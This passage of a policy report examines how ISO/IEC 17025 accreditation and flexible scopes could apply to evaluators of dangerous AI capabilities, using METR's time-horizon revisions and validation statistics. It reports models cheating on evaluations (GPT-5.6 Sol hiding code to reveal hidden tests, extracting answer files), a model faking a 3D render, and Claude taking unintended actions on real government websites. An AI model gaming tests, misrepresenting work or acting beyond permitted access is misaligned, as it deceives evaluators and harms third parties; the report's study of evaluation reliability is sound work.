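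The department also considered certifying individual assurance processes, such as a bias audit. It worried that certification is static and would make it harder for firms to update their services as practice improved. A flexible scope addresses much the same worry in accreditation, but the roadmap does not mention flexible scopes when it discusses accreditation. *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), from ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants, also treats the limited number of standards as the main drawback of accreditation.

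### Standards that a scope could cite

Since the roadmap appeared, ISO and its sister organisation IEC have published one general standard for testing AI and made some progress on more specific ones.

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Overview of testing AI systems | In force since November 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 42119-7 | Red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail | In development since March 2025, with a target of December 2027 |
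| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 | Assessing generative AI that takes text and returns text, including benchmarks and red teaming | Early draft in June 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 42119-11 | AI benchmarks | In development |
| ISO/IEC 42007 | Conformity assessment of AI systems | In development, with DAkkS taking part |

ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 applies an existing series of software testing standards to AI, according to ISO (2025). Testers using it choose their methods according to the system's risks. ETRI, the South Korean research institute that first proposed it, says that it adds stages for testing a model and its data, and covers tests for bias, deliberately misleading inputs and performance that declines over time. ETRI expects it to support accredited testing, but also calls it a general standard on which later ones will build. An accreditation scope could cite it as a framework, but the evaluator would still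 have to write and validate its own tasks and scoring rules, because a general standard does not specify which hacking challenges to set or how many times to run them.

The proposed ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 would be more useful for that. Singapore put it forward to make benchmark and red-teaming results easier to reproduce and compare, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks and is contributing to the work, says it is meant to settle what makes a benchmark useful. Those criteria would give assessors something to compare an evaluator's validation file with.

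However, ISO describes its planned scope as prompt-based systems that turn text into text. Asking a chatbot for dangerous instructions and grading the reply fits that description. In a capture-the-flag challenge, by contrast, the model runs commands, reads files and changes its approach when something fails. The drafters may interpret the scope broadly, but as described it would fit many tests of chatbots better than tests of AI agents.

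### Is any evaluator of dangerous capabilities accredited?

As of 5 December 2026, none of the schemes and announcements described above includes an evaluator accredited under ISO/IEC 17025 to test models for dangerous capabilities, with either a fixed or a flexible scope. This finding is based on announcements and policy documents, without an entry-by-entry search of the registers kept by UKAS, DAkkS and the American bodies A2LA and NVLAP. Accreditation bodies do not announce every laboratory they accredit, so an evaluator could have been accredited for this work without publicity.

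Searching a register for "artificial intelligence" could miss some evaluators, because they might appear under software testing or information security, and a general entry might not mention language models. NVLAP, run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), organises its accreditation into programmes, and NIST lists documents for fields such as acoustics, electric motors and carpets. An evaluator could apply there only if a programme suited its work.

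An evaluator also gains little from applying for accreditation unless somebody asks for it. Accreditation costs money and staff time, and a developer can hire the team it wants to test its next model whether or not the team is accredited.

### Who will want outside evaluators?

Legal demand for outside checks on AI is growing, but most of the new demand does not appear to require accreditation. The closest link to accreditation is in the EU's AI Act, which requires some high-risk biometric systems to be assessed before sale by an outside organisation that a government has designated as a notified body. An organisation can use accreditation to prove its competence, but the Act also accepts other evidence. DEKRA has its Dutch accreditation but had not announced a designation by mid-October 2026, and neither had BSI, according to Biometric Update. The EU has postponed the requirements for this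 group of high-risk systems to December 2027.

The EU relies on a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, for the most capable general-purpose models. Developers that sign it agree to use independent outside evaluators in many cases. Under the code, these evaluators should know the risk in question, have experience testing models and protect confidential information. They do not need accreditation, so each developer has to decide whether an evaluator is qualified and be ready to defend that choice to the EU's AI Office.

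Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported that month. Neither measure appears to require accreditation, and the White House deadline is too soon for an accreditation body to develop a scheme and assess anyone under it.

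An auditor of an AI developer might only check whether the company ran the tests its safety policy promised, without testing any models. ISO/IEC 17025 would then be the wrong standard, and accountancy firms could work under the standards they already use. Esther Mallowah, head of technology policy at ICAEW, suggests that one of these, ISAE 3000, can apply to AI assurance, though whether it is sufficient is open to debate. An auditor who relied on an outside evaluator's score would still need some reason to believe it, and a published scope backed by validation records could provide one.

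## Which changes to an AI evaluation suite would a flexible scope allow?

An auditor could rely on an evaluator's published scope only if it covered the version of the suite that produced the score. Some revisions to a suite only repair a faulty task, while others change how the evaluator decides whether a model has succeeded.

### How METR revised its time-horizon suite

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, has documented its revisions in unusual detail. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, which describes a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. The model then attempts each task six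 times, and METR fits a curve relating its chance of success to the time a person needs. The curve has this form:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model has a 50 per cent chance of success on a task as long as its horizon. If b were 1 and the horizon two hours, the model would succeed in 80 per cent of its attempts at half-hour tasks and 20 per cent at eight-hour tasks.

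In January 2026 METR (2026) released version 1.1 of the suite, which grew from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, rewriting the definition of some and correcting the estimated human time for others. The number of tasks that would take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The new tasks came from HCAST, a collection that had supplied part of the first version, and they had passed METR's quality checks since that version. METR generally changed or dropped a task because its description was confusing, its scoring contained errors, or a model could easily score points without doing the work.

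METR also replaced Vivaria, the software it had built in 2023 to run the tests, with Inspect, an open-source framework from the AI Security Institute. It then re-estimated time horizons for 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. It left out the others because they were no longer publicly available, would have needed a substantially different scaffold, or had been far behind the best models when they came out. The table shows the seven models for which METR lists both an old and a new figure.

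| Model | Time horizon on the old suite (minutes) | Time horizon on the new suite (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Time-horizon estimates fell for the old models and rose for the recent ones, so progress looked faster. Since 2023, the time horizon had doubled every 165 days on the old suite and every 131 days on the new one. For six of the seven models, the new estimate lay within the old confidence interval, but those intervals were wide. GPT-5's ran from 68 to 281 minutes.

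METR attributed most of the changes to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. To see how much the software mattered, it ran five models on the old tasks with both systems. The time horizon of o3 was 94 minutes on Vivaria and 78 on Inspect, while that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 122 on Vivaria and 164 on Inspect. When METR compared scores task by task, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on Vivaria, apparently because its scaffold got slightly better performance from them. On the new tasks the difference almost disappeared, and o3 had time horizons of 116 and 119 minutes.

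METR thought that its new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, but it considered the suite better overall and worth "this slight change in the quantity being estimated". A laboratory that measures cadmium can replace all its instruments and still be measuring cadmium. The measured ash content of flour, however, can depend on the furnace temperature, and two different figures can both be correct. A time horizon similarly depends on the set of tasks used to measure it. ILAC's freedom over methods covers methods equivalent to the accredited ones, so an accreditation body could reasonably ask whether a suite that raises GPT-5's score by 55 per cent is equivalent to the one it replaced.

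### Other reasons for revising a suite

Evaluators sometimes change a score without changing the tasks. METR (2026) reported in March that it had corrected a mistake in the statistical model behind its curves, which cut the time horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent and those of earlier ones by less. It explained that its results were becoming more sensitive to modelling choices as the suite became saturated. A suite is saturated when models solve nearly all of its tasks. The position of the curve then depends on the few tasks they still fail, so small decisions about how to fit it change the estimated time horizon substantially.

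Saturation is also the main reason for adding harder tasks. METR (2026) said in its progress report for February 2026 that even the enlarged suite, released about a month earlier, was nearly saturated. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR published its next revision on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described abilities that were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and some that are more open-ended. In one, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. In another, models graded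 philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, shows how quickly scores can rise. It gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as drawing a floor plan or making an advertisement, and counts how often human evaluators judge the result at least as good as a paid professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when the index was released in October 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its new model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Scores can still go higher, but at this rate the index will soon need harder projects.

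Better test conditions may explain part of the rise. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published when the record was 15.8 per cent, describes stronger scaffolds than before. The centre had begun to run each developer's models in a commercial coding agent, with an added tool for operating graphical programs. It also gave the models up to 24 hours for each project and a graphics processor where needed.

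Evaluators may also have to change a test because it has become dangerous to run. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. Anthropic then suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. For tasks that relied on the web, evaluators would now have to supply stored copies of pages, and these might not include one that a resourceful model would have found.

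### Sorting the changes

If the model is the object under test and the suite is the method, the characteristic being measured is the model's ability at some kind of work. Testing a newly released model is then only a change of object, much like testing a new food. The table sorts the harder cases by the degree of freedom each would use. Accreditation bodies wrote the rules for other fields, so the table's verdicts are inferences from them.

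| Change to the suite | Degree of freedom | Inside a flexible scope? |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks of the same kind | Method | Inside |
| Harder tasks | Method performance (measuring range) | Borderline |
| New scaffold | Method | Inside |
| Stronger elicitation | Method performance | Inside for more time or better instructions, outside for retraining the model |
| Live internet access removed | Method | Borderline |
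| A model replaces human graders | Method | Outside, unless assessors have already examined the evaluator's use of model graders |
| New risk domain | Characteristic | Outside |
| Trials with human participants | None of the four fits | Outside |

Adding tasks of the same kind is an ordinary revision of an in-house method. The 73 tasks METR added needed the same people, software and checks as its existing tasks, so a body such as Accredia, which looks at whether the technique has changed, would probably allow them. PJLA's F5 code could be harder to meet because it requires equivalence to an accredited method.

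Adding harder tasks extends a suite's measuring range, as when a laboratory starts reporting cadmium at lower concentrations. A testing laboratory may do this if it can validate the extension, which is difficult for long tasks. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Difficulty also rises less consistently with task length than is assumed when a curve is fitted to success against human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes and rose steadily elsewhere. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold steps.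 The Center for AI Safety found that success on the Remote Labor Index did not fall at all as human time rose. An evaluator adding forty-hour tasks may therefore have every skill it needs and still be unable to show that its old curve applies to them.

A new scaffold resembles a new instrument that works on the same principle. METR's comparison of Vivaria with Inspect is close to what OLAS wants from a laboratory that replaces an automated analyser. But OLAS requires the laboratory to wait for an auditor to accept each comparison. METR chooses a scaffold for each model, after trying it on a small set of practice tasks, so the same rule could delay the evaluation of each new model.

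Stronger elicitation is like a solvent that extracts more pesticide from the soil. For the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety added a "worker-critic loop", in which one agent does the work and another reviews it as a demanding client would, until the critic is satisfied or the budget runs out. The default budget is 50 dollars a project, but Claude Fable 5 received 150 because it costs more to run. Setting up the loop needs no new competence from people who can already operate agents. Retraining the model to bring out a hidden ability is different because it requires staff who know how to train models and access to the model's internal parameters.

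Cutting off internet access changes the test environment. For that kind of change, the Standards Council of Canada requires a laboratory only to verify that the effect is insignificant. The effect would be insignificant for a self-contained puzzle. But if the task was to research a target online, the evaluator would be testing something else and would have to validate the task again or drop it.

The case against letting a model replace human graders without assessment rests on an experiment by the Center for AI Safety. Human evaluation is expensive, so the centre built an automated judge, an agent that opens both pieces of work and decides whether a client would accept the AI's. It adjusted the judge until its overall pass rate on four earlier systems roughly matched the human rate of 3.3 per cent. It then tried the judge on two newer models:

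| Model | Pass rate from human evaluators | Pass rate from the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it was fit for following relative progress but not for reporting how much work a model could do. The centre says the scores were too high because judging the work takes the same skills with professional software that the models lack. GPT-5.5, for example, delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, alongside a crude 3D model. A judge that never opened the 3D file would not notice that the picture was fake. This is a problem for a flexible scope because the centre's check on the older systems had looked satisfactory. An evaluator with the same evidence could have approved the judge in good faith and issued scores two or three times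 too high for the new models that customers cared about most.

INAB's rule against moving from manual to automated systems supports the same conclusion, but Accredia's preference for automated instruments in microbiology weighs against it. Neither body was thinking of an instrument that might become unreliable with each new kind of sample.

Moving from hacking to a new risk domain, such as biological weapons, would require different staff, unlike ILAC's example of moving from cadmium to other trace elements. An evaluator with excellent security researchers would still need biologists to write the tasks and recognise dangerous answers. OLAS rules out new "technical domains" as well as new measurement principles, so the evaluator would need an extension in Luxembourg even if both kinds of test worked in the same way. Smaller moves within hacking, for example from web servers to the control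 systems of a power station, would be harder to classify.

In a human trial, an evaluator might recruit a hundred novices, give half of them the model and compare how well the two groups do a task. The trial measures what people achieve with the model's help, which a score for the model alone cannot show. The evaluator has to know how many volunteers it needs, recruit them, obtain their consent and assign them to groups at random. METR already pays professionals to work through its tasks and times them. That experience would help, but running a controlled trial is much more complicated.

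### What is the measurement principle of an AI evaluation?

Several of these verdicts depend on what counts as a new measurement principle. OLAS's definition, written for laboratory science, does not fit a model's behaviour. Somebody will have to replace it, and the new definition could be very broad or very narrow.

On the broad reading, scored task completion is a single principle that covers any evaluation that gives a model a task and scores the outcome, whatever the task and scoring method. Cofrac's scope for security laboratories offers some support for this reading, because its principles are activities such as vulnerability analysis. METR's finding that moving to different software made little difference to its results also offers some support.

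The broad reading of "principle" would allow too many changes. An evaluator could switch from testing hacking to testing biology, or from scoring with software checks to scoring with a model grader, without introducing a new principle. Only a trial with human participants would clearly introduce one. The limit on new competence would then be almost the only restriction, and accreditation bodies may not yet know which competences matter in AI evaluation. The equivalent in chemistry would be a principle called "the instrument responds to the sample", which would group atomic absorption with ICP, although Accredia keeps them separate.

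The narrow reading treats each kind of elicitation and each kind of scoring as a separate competence. The automated judge is good evidence for this reading because it suggests that two ways of scoring can measure different things. Human and automated graders assessed the same models' work and arrived at very different rates. METR has likewise found that agents' performance drops substantially when it scores their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

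But the narrow reading could make a flexible scope nearly useless to an evaluator. An evaluator that used five scaffolds and three kinds of scoring might need assessors to confirm 15 combinations. Each new coding agent would add three more, and developers release new agents often, so the evaluator would again face the delay that flexible scopes are meant to remove.

It would be better to draw the line between the two and define the principle by how the evaluator establishes success. A software check that the model has reached a required end state, such as finding the flag, would be one principle, judgement by qualified people another, and judgement by a model a third. Scaffolds and elicitation would count as preparation of the sample, which the evaluator may change if it validates the change.

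The line belongs there because the type of scoring largely determines which errors can occur and what evidence would reveal them. An evaluator tests a software check by running it on attempts with known outcomes and counting the mistakes. For human graders, the evaluator needs to know how often two of them agree. A model grader needs to be compared with human judgements of work from the newest models, because agreement on older work proved misleading. To check a change of scaffold, the evaluator only needs to run the same tasks in both scaffolds and compare the scores.

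INAB would object to allowing changes in elicitation under a flexible scope, since it counts sample preparation as part of the technique. Elicitation can affect a score more than scoring does, but a large effect does not by itself make a new measurement principle. A laboratory that switches to a much stronger solvent deals with the effect through validation. Retraining a model would still need an extension of scope, because the evaluator would have to show a skill that assessors had not seen.

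On this definition, METR's January 2026 revision would have stayed within one principle, because its tasks had clear success criteria that software could check. The November revision included evaluations that models had designed, which METR's own researchers scored. Under a scope that covered only software checks, METR would have needed an extension before it could report those scores as accredited. It could have used the rest of the November suite without one, as long as it could validate the longer tasks.

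### A draft scope entry for autonomous cyber tasks

OLAS asks laboratories to state the technical field, the objects tested, the characteristics measured, the principle and the methods, and lets them add a measuring range. The hypothetical entry below follows that list. Its flexibility clause adapts the standard clause that OLAS prints under its scopes.

| Part of the entry | Draft wording |
|---|---|
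| Technical field | Security testing of AI models |
| Object tested | Language models operating computer systems through a scaffold |
| Characteristic measured | Success rate in finding and exploiting weaknesses in isolated computer networks, without human help |
| Measurement principle | Repeated attempts at set tasks, with software checking whether the model reached the required end state |
| Method | In-house suite, in the version on the evaluator's list |
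| Measuring range | Tasks that took skilled people between 10 minutes and 16 hours |
| Flexibility | The evaluator may add, change and remove tasks and may change the scaffold and elicitation. It may not introduce new measurement principles, retrain models or extend the measuring range without assessment. A current list of versions is available on request. |

Suppose an evaluator holds this entry and its suite has 60 tasks. The latest model it tested solved 55 of them, so the suite can no longer tell strong models apart, and a developer's next model arrives in three weeks. The evaluator plans the following changes:

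- It removes five tasks, two of them because models had found the flag in a configuration file without breaking in.
- It writes 20 new tasks, which took security professionals between 2 and 14 hours.
- It adopts a new scaffold with a second agent that criticises the first, and doubles the number of steps a model may take.
- It replaces live internet access with stored copies of websites.
- It builds four attacks on larger networks, each of which it expects to take a person about 40 hours.
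- It has a model read the records of failed attempts and award partial credit.
- It sends volunteers deceptive emails written by the model and counts how many click.

The scope entry covers the removed and new tasks, which bring the suite to 75 tasks. It also covers the scaffold and the extra steps once the evaluator has validated them. The evaluator can use the stored websites if it shows that models do about as well with them as with live access, or if it leaves out the tasks where they do not. The entry does not cover the forty-hour attacks, because they exceed the measuring range. It also does not cover the email test or the use of a model to award partial credit, because both introduce a new principle. The email test also requires competence with human participants.

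The evaluator can still run the three excluded tests for the developer, but it must report the results as unaccredited. If the new model is very strong, it may solve most of the 75 accredited tasks. The developer would then learn more from the forty-hour attacks, even though the accredited results would be more reliable.

Which changes a flexible scope allows depends largely on how the principle is worded. If the entry had said only "scored task completion", the evaluator could have introduced partial credit without an assessment, even if the model that awards it made errors. If the entry had named the old scaffold and its version number, the evaluator could not have used the new one without an assessment. In Luxembourg, OLAS is responsible for how a scope expresses the activity, but in practice an accreditation body new to AI would probably rely heavily on the wording its first applicant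 proposed, and other evaluators may then have to accept that wording.

### Accredited scores and opinions about safety

Even the best-worded scope entry would cover only a score. A developer, a regulator or a newspaper will usually want to know whether the model is safe, and accreditation bodies treat the answer as an opinion rather than a test result. EA's *The Assessment and Accreditation of Opinions and Interpretations using ISO/IEC 17025:2017* (EA-4/23, 2019), guidance for European accreditation bodies, defines an opinion as an extension of a test result by a technically qualified person, using knowledge and professional judgement.

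A test report may contain results, statements of conformity and opinions. "The model completed 41 of 75 tasks" is a result. If the developer and the evaluator agreed in advance that completing more than 30 tasks exceeds the developer's safety threshold, then "the model exceeds the threshold" is a statement of conformity. EA does not count it as an opinion because it follows from the result and the agreed rule, without anyone exercising judgement. "This model could give substantial help to a criminal group with modest skills" is an opinion.

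An accredited laboratory may offer opinions of that sort. The accreditation body assesses the staff who give these opinions and the process they use. The laboratory must authorise those staff by name or role, document the basis of each opinion and clearly label it as an opinion. EA expects more extensive records of their qualifications, including examples of past work in the field. An accreditation body may, but need not, show on the scope which tests include opinions. A security specialist at an evaluator could plausibly qualify, and might conclude from the pattern of successes and failures that the model is good at finding weaknesses but navigates large networks poorly.

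EA requires an opinion to rest on the results from the item tested. In one of its examples, a forensic laboratory that examines a knife and a cut garment may say that the knife could have made the cut. In another, a laboratory tests the strength of a single metal bolt, concludes that the factory controls its production well and recommends certification. EA rejects that opinion because the laboratory has never examined the factory.

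The statement "the model is safe" resembles the opinion about the bolt. Whether people will come to harm depends on the developer's safeguards, who can use the model, what tools they connect to it, and risks the suite didn't test. For example, a low score on 75 hacking tasks doesn't measure the risk from biological weapons. EA tells accreditation bodies not to let laboratories use opinions as a substitute for product certification, although a certification body can consider a test report along with other evidence. So an accreditation body that followed EA's guidance should refuse to accredit the statement, however good the evaluator was.

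Some of EA's other examples transfer easily to AI. A calibration laboratory that has checked an instrument at three points may advise its customer never to rely on readings beyond them. METR gives a similar warning about time horizons above 16 hours. A laboratory that has tested a right-handed door lock may say that the same lock, set up as left-handed, would have given the same results, but it may not issue reports for other locks. Similarly, an evaluator could say, if it had good grounds, that a model would have scored the same under a different product name. If the developer retrained the model and kept the name, the evaluator would have to test it again.

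## Can a revised suite be validated before its results are needed?

The evaluator with the cyber suite had three weeks to revise it before the developer's next model arrived, and would then have limited time to test the model before release. In those three weeks it could check that its new tasks worked, that its software scored them correctly, and how scores on the new suite related to scores on the old one. Until the model arrived, it could not check whether its scaffold and instructions would draw out what the model could do.

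### How long do evaluators have?

The EU's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that developers often allow much less. Outside evaluators had about a week each with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

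Government testers in the United States may get more time. A June 2026 executive order asks developers to give the federal government access up to 30 days before release, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Taking part is voluntary, and the White House had not published its testing framework by September, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the 30 days testers have.

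An evaluator may also get no access to a model before its release. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that the AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release but had no early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, which came out on 1 September 2026. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold their newest models from the institute until American authorities had tested them.

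METR says that even when the suite is ready, one of its time-horizon evaluations takes at least one to two weeks. The roughly 1,000 runs could in theory finish in a day, but the software breaks down, some tasks turn out to need repairs, and several people then review the runs in which the model may have cheated. In an early account of its work, the AI Security Institute described three levels of testing. Light automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. Standard tests, in which staff work on elicitation by hand, take one to two weeks, and the most thorough tests, which can include human trials, take several weeks.

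A one-week window is enough for light tests with a finished suite. Charnock and colleagues think evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new methods, adapt existing ones, build scaffolds for the model or rerun failed tests. An evaluator that starts revising its suite when the model arrives will probably not finish in time.

The slowest part of a revision is likely to be timing people on the tasks. The evaluator's 20 new tasks took security professionals between 2 and 14 hours. If three professionals attempted each task and the average was 8 hours, the work came to 480 hours, or 12 working weeks for one person. Twelve people could do it in a week, if the evaluator could hire them all at once. Timing the four forty-hour attacks in the same way would take another 480 hours. Failed attempts add more hours, because METR's method excludes them from the average. The amount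 of work may be why METR relies for some tasks on experts' estimates or on times from its own quality checks.

### A validation plan for every revision

An evaluator could adopt a general validation plan of the kind the Standards Council of Canada allows. An accreditation body would assess the plan when it granted the flexible scope, and the evaluator would then follow it each time it revised the suite.

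The AI Security Institute has used a similar approach, which it calls preregistration. Before it sets up a new model, it designs, reviews and approves its experiments and a draft of the report. The draft covers the tasks, baselines, scoring rules and analysis, and the kinds of claims the institute expects to make. For elicitation, the institute approves only the procedure in advance, and staff choose the final instructions and settings once they have the model. It adopted this approach because testers often have too little time just before a release to check quality easily.

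A standing plan for the cyber suite might contain the following checks. The figures are illustrative.

| Check | What the evaluator does | Criterion | Possible before the model arrives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks can be solved | Somebody who did not write the task completes it with the instructions and tools a model would get | One full solution for every task | Yes |
| Scoring is correct | Runs the scoring software on attempts with known outcomes, including deliberate cheating | At most 1 wrong verdict in 100 | Yes, except for kinds of cheating nobody has thought of |
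| Runs are repeatable | Runs a reference model six times on every task | Scores from the first and last three runs within 5 points | Yes for reference models |
| Graders agree (if the suite uses them) | Two experts grade the same work separately, and a model grader's marks go beside theirs | Agreement on 90 per cent of the work | Only on older models' work |
| Versions are linked | Runs reference models on the old and new suites | A stated difference with its margin of error | Yes |
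| Elicitation suits the model | Compares scaffolds, instructions and budgets on practice tasks | No alternative clearly beats the chosen set-up | No |

The first check is needed because faulty tasks survive ordinary quality control. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from OpenAI, it read many failed runs by an earlier version of the model. Seven tasks had caused some of the failures because they assumed tools the model did not have or gave ambiguous instructions. Leaving them out raised the model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes.

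METR called this "a highly biased procedure" because it had looked for faulty tasks only among those the model failed, and dropping such tasks can only raise the model's score. A standing plan should therefore require staff to read a sample of successful runs as well. The same seven tasks had lowered GPT-5's score by about as much, so removing them hardly changed the comparison between the two models.

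### Checks that need the new model

The most important of these is whether the elicitation suits the model, and METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows why staff cannot settle this in advance. OpenAI's interface lacked an option to generate several responses at once, so METR's scaffold used more tokens (the units of text a model processes) for each action. METR raised the limit to 32 million tokens per attempt, the highest it had used, then checked whether the model would gain from more and found that it gained little beyond 5 million.

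METR also tried OpenAI's own scaffold for the model and a simple one that condensed earlier work to save space. Both seemed to do worse than METR's usual scaffold, and OpenAI's gave a time horizon of less than an hour. But technical problems kept METR from running all three on exactly the same tasks, so the comparison was still preliminary when METR published. An accredited evaluator could put the same evidence in its validation file, and an assessor would have to decide whether it was enough.

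Part of the evidence was OpenAI's assurance to METR that it had shared any technique known to improve the model's performance drastically. METR did not verify this, and an outside evaluator probably cannot, since it would have to know what the developer's staff have tried.

A new model can also upset a suite that nobody has changed. In June 2026 METR (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the suite it had released in January. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would score its work, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts:

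| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Seven months earlier, counting cheating as success had raised the estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max only from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes. Scoring checks that were adequate for one model were inadequate for a later one, much as a method that extracts pesticide from sandy soil may fail on peat. A plan could guard against this with a stopping rule, such as issuing no accredited time horizon if the estimate more than doubles when the evaluator changes how it counts cheating.

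Some of this work could be done earlier on a proxy. The AI Security Institute has considered doing most of its testing on an earlier version of the model that is sufficiently similar to the one the developer will release, but it regarded the definition of "sufficiently similar" as an open scientific question. An evaluator could reduce the risk of relying on a proxy that differs too much by rerunning its practice tasks on the final version and starting over if the scores differed. This check matters even with a generous window because, as Charnock and colleagues point out, a developer may change a model considerably in the 20 business days before release.

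The other way is to put evaluators inside the company. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Evaluators with this access could try scaffolds on a model before Anthropic finished it, but an accreditation body would want to know how they stayed impartial.

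### Linking the old suite to the new one

Suppose the new model solves 55 per cent of the revised suite. The developer will want to know what its previous model would have scored on those tasks. The evaluator can run that model, or another reference model, on both versions. If the reference model scores about the same on each, the two suites are about equally hard for it. How close the scores must be depends on the number of tasks.

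If a model has a true success rate p on tasks of this kind, and a suite contains n independent tasks, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error measures how much a score typically differs from the true rate because of chance in which tasks are in the suite and how each attempt goes. For a true rate of 60 per cent and 100 tasks, it is √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or 4.9 percentage points. The scores on the old and new suites each have their own error, so the standard error of the difference between them is √2 times as large, or 6.9 points. At the 95 per cent level, the evaluator can rule out chance only if the gap exceeds 1.96 times that, about 14 points. If a reference model scored 60 per cent on the old suite and 50 per cent on the new one, the evaluator could not conclude that the new suite was harder.

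With 400 tasks in each suite, the threshold falls to about 7 points. Halving the threshold requires four times as many tasks, so an evaluator would need about 2,050 tasks in each suite to detect gaps of 3 points.

The true difference must be larger than these thresholds for the evaluator to detect it reliably. If the new suite were truly 14 points harder, the measured gap would fall below 14 about half the time, and the evaluator would miss the change. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the true difference must be about 19 points with 100 tasks or 10 points with 400.

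The formula also assumes that tasks are independent, and they often are not. METR's suite of about 230 tasks comes from about 80 families of 1 to 20 fairly similar tasks. If all 230 tasks were independent, the threshold would be about 9 points. If every task in a family succeeded or failed together, the suite would provide only about 80 independent results, and the threshold would be about 15 points. The actual threshold is somewhere between 9 and 15 points.

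Repeating the runs helps only modestly. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and gave mixed results on the rest. Only the tasks with mixed results benefit from repetition. If the model succeeds half the time on those, running each of 100 tasks six times instead of once reduces the threshold from about 14 points to 12. More runs make the score on these particular tasks more precise, but the evaluator still learns little about whether it happened to choose hard ones.

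Sharing tasks between the suites helps much more. The evaluator's old suite had 60 tasks and its new one has 75. If the two had no tasks in common, the threshold for a reference model with a 60 per cent success rate would be about 17 points. But 55 tasks appear in both, and for those the luck of which ones were chosen largely cancels out. If the reference model gets the same result on each shared task both times, the threshold drops to about 7 points, about the same as for two separate suites of 400 tasks each. Variation between runs would raise it somewhat.

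Shared tasks also separate two causes of a changed score. If the reference model does worse on tasks that have not changed, the cause must be the scaffold, the software or chance. If it does worse only on the new tasks, they are harder. METR's January revision allows this kind of check because, by METR's count, 115 of the 228 tasks in the new suite carried over with the same definition.

A reference model that scores near zero on the harder tasks provides almost no link. In the formula for time horizons, with b equal to 1, a model with a one-hour horizon succeeds in 2.4 per cent of attempts at forty-hour tasks and 1.2 per cent of attempts at eighty-hour tasks. With 100 tasks, that is about two successes and about one, so doubling the task length would hardly change the model's score. The same change would lower the score of a model with a forty-hour horizon from 50 per cent to 33, a larger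 drop than chance would explain. The standard error of a 2.4 per cent score is only 1.5 points, which conceals how little can be learned about difficulty from the score.

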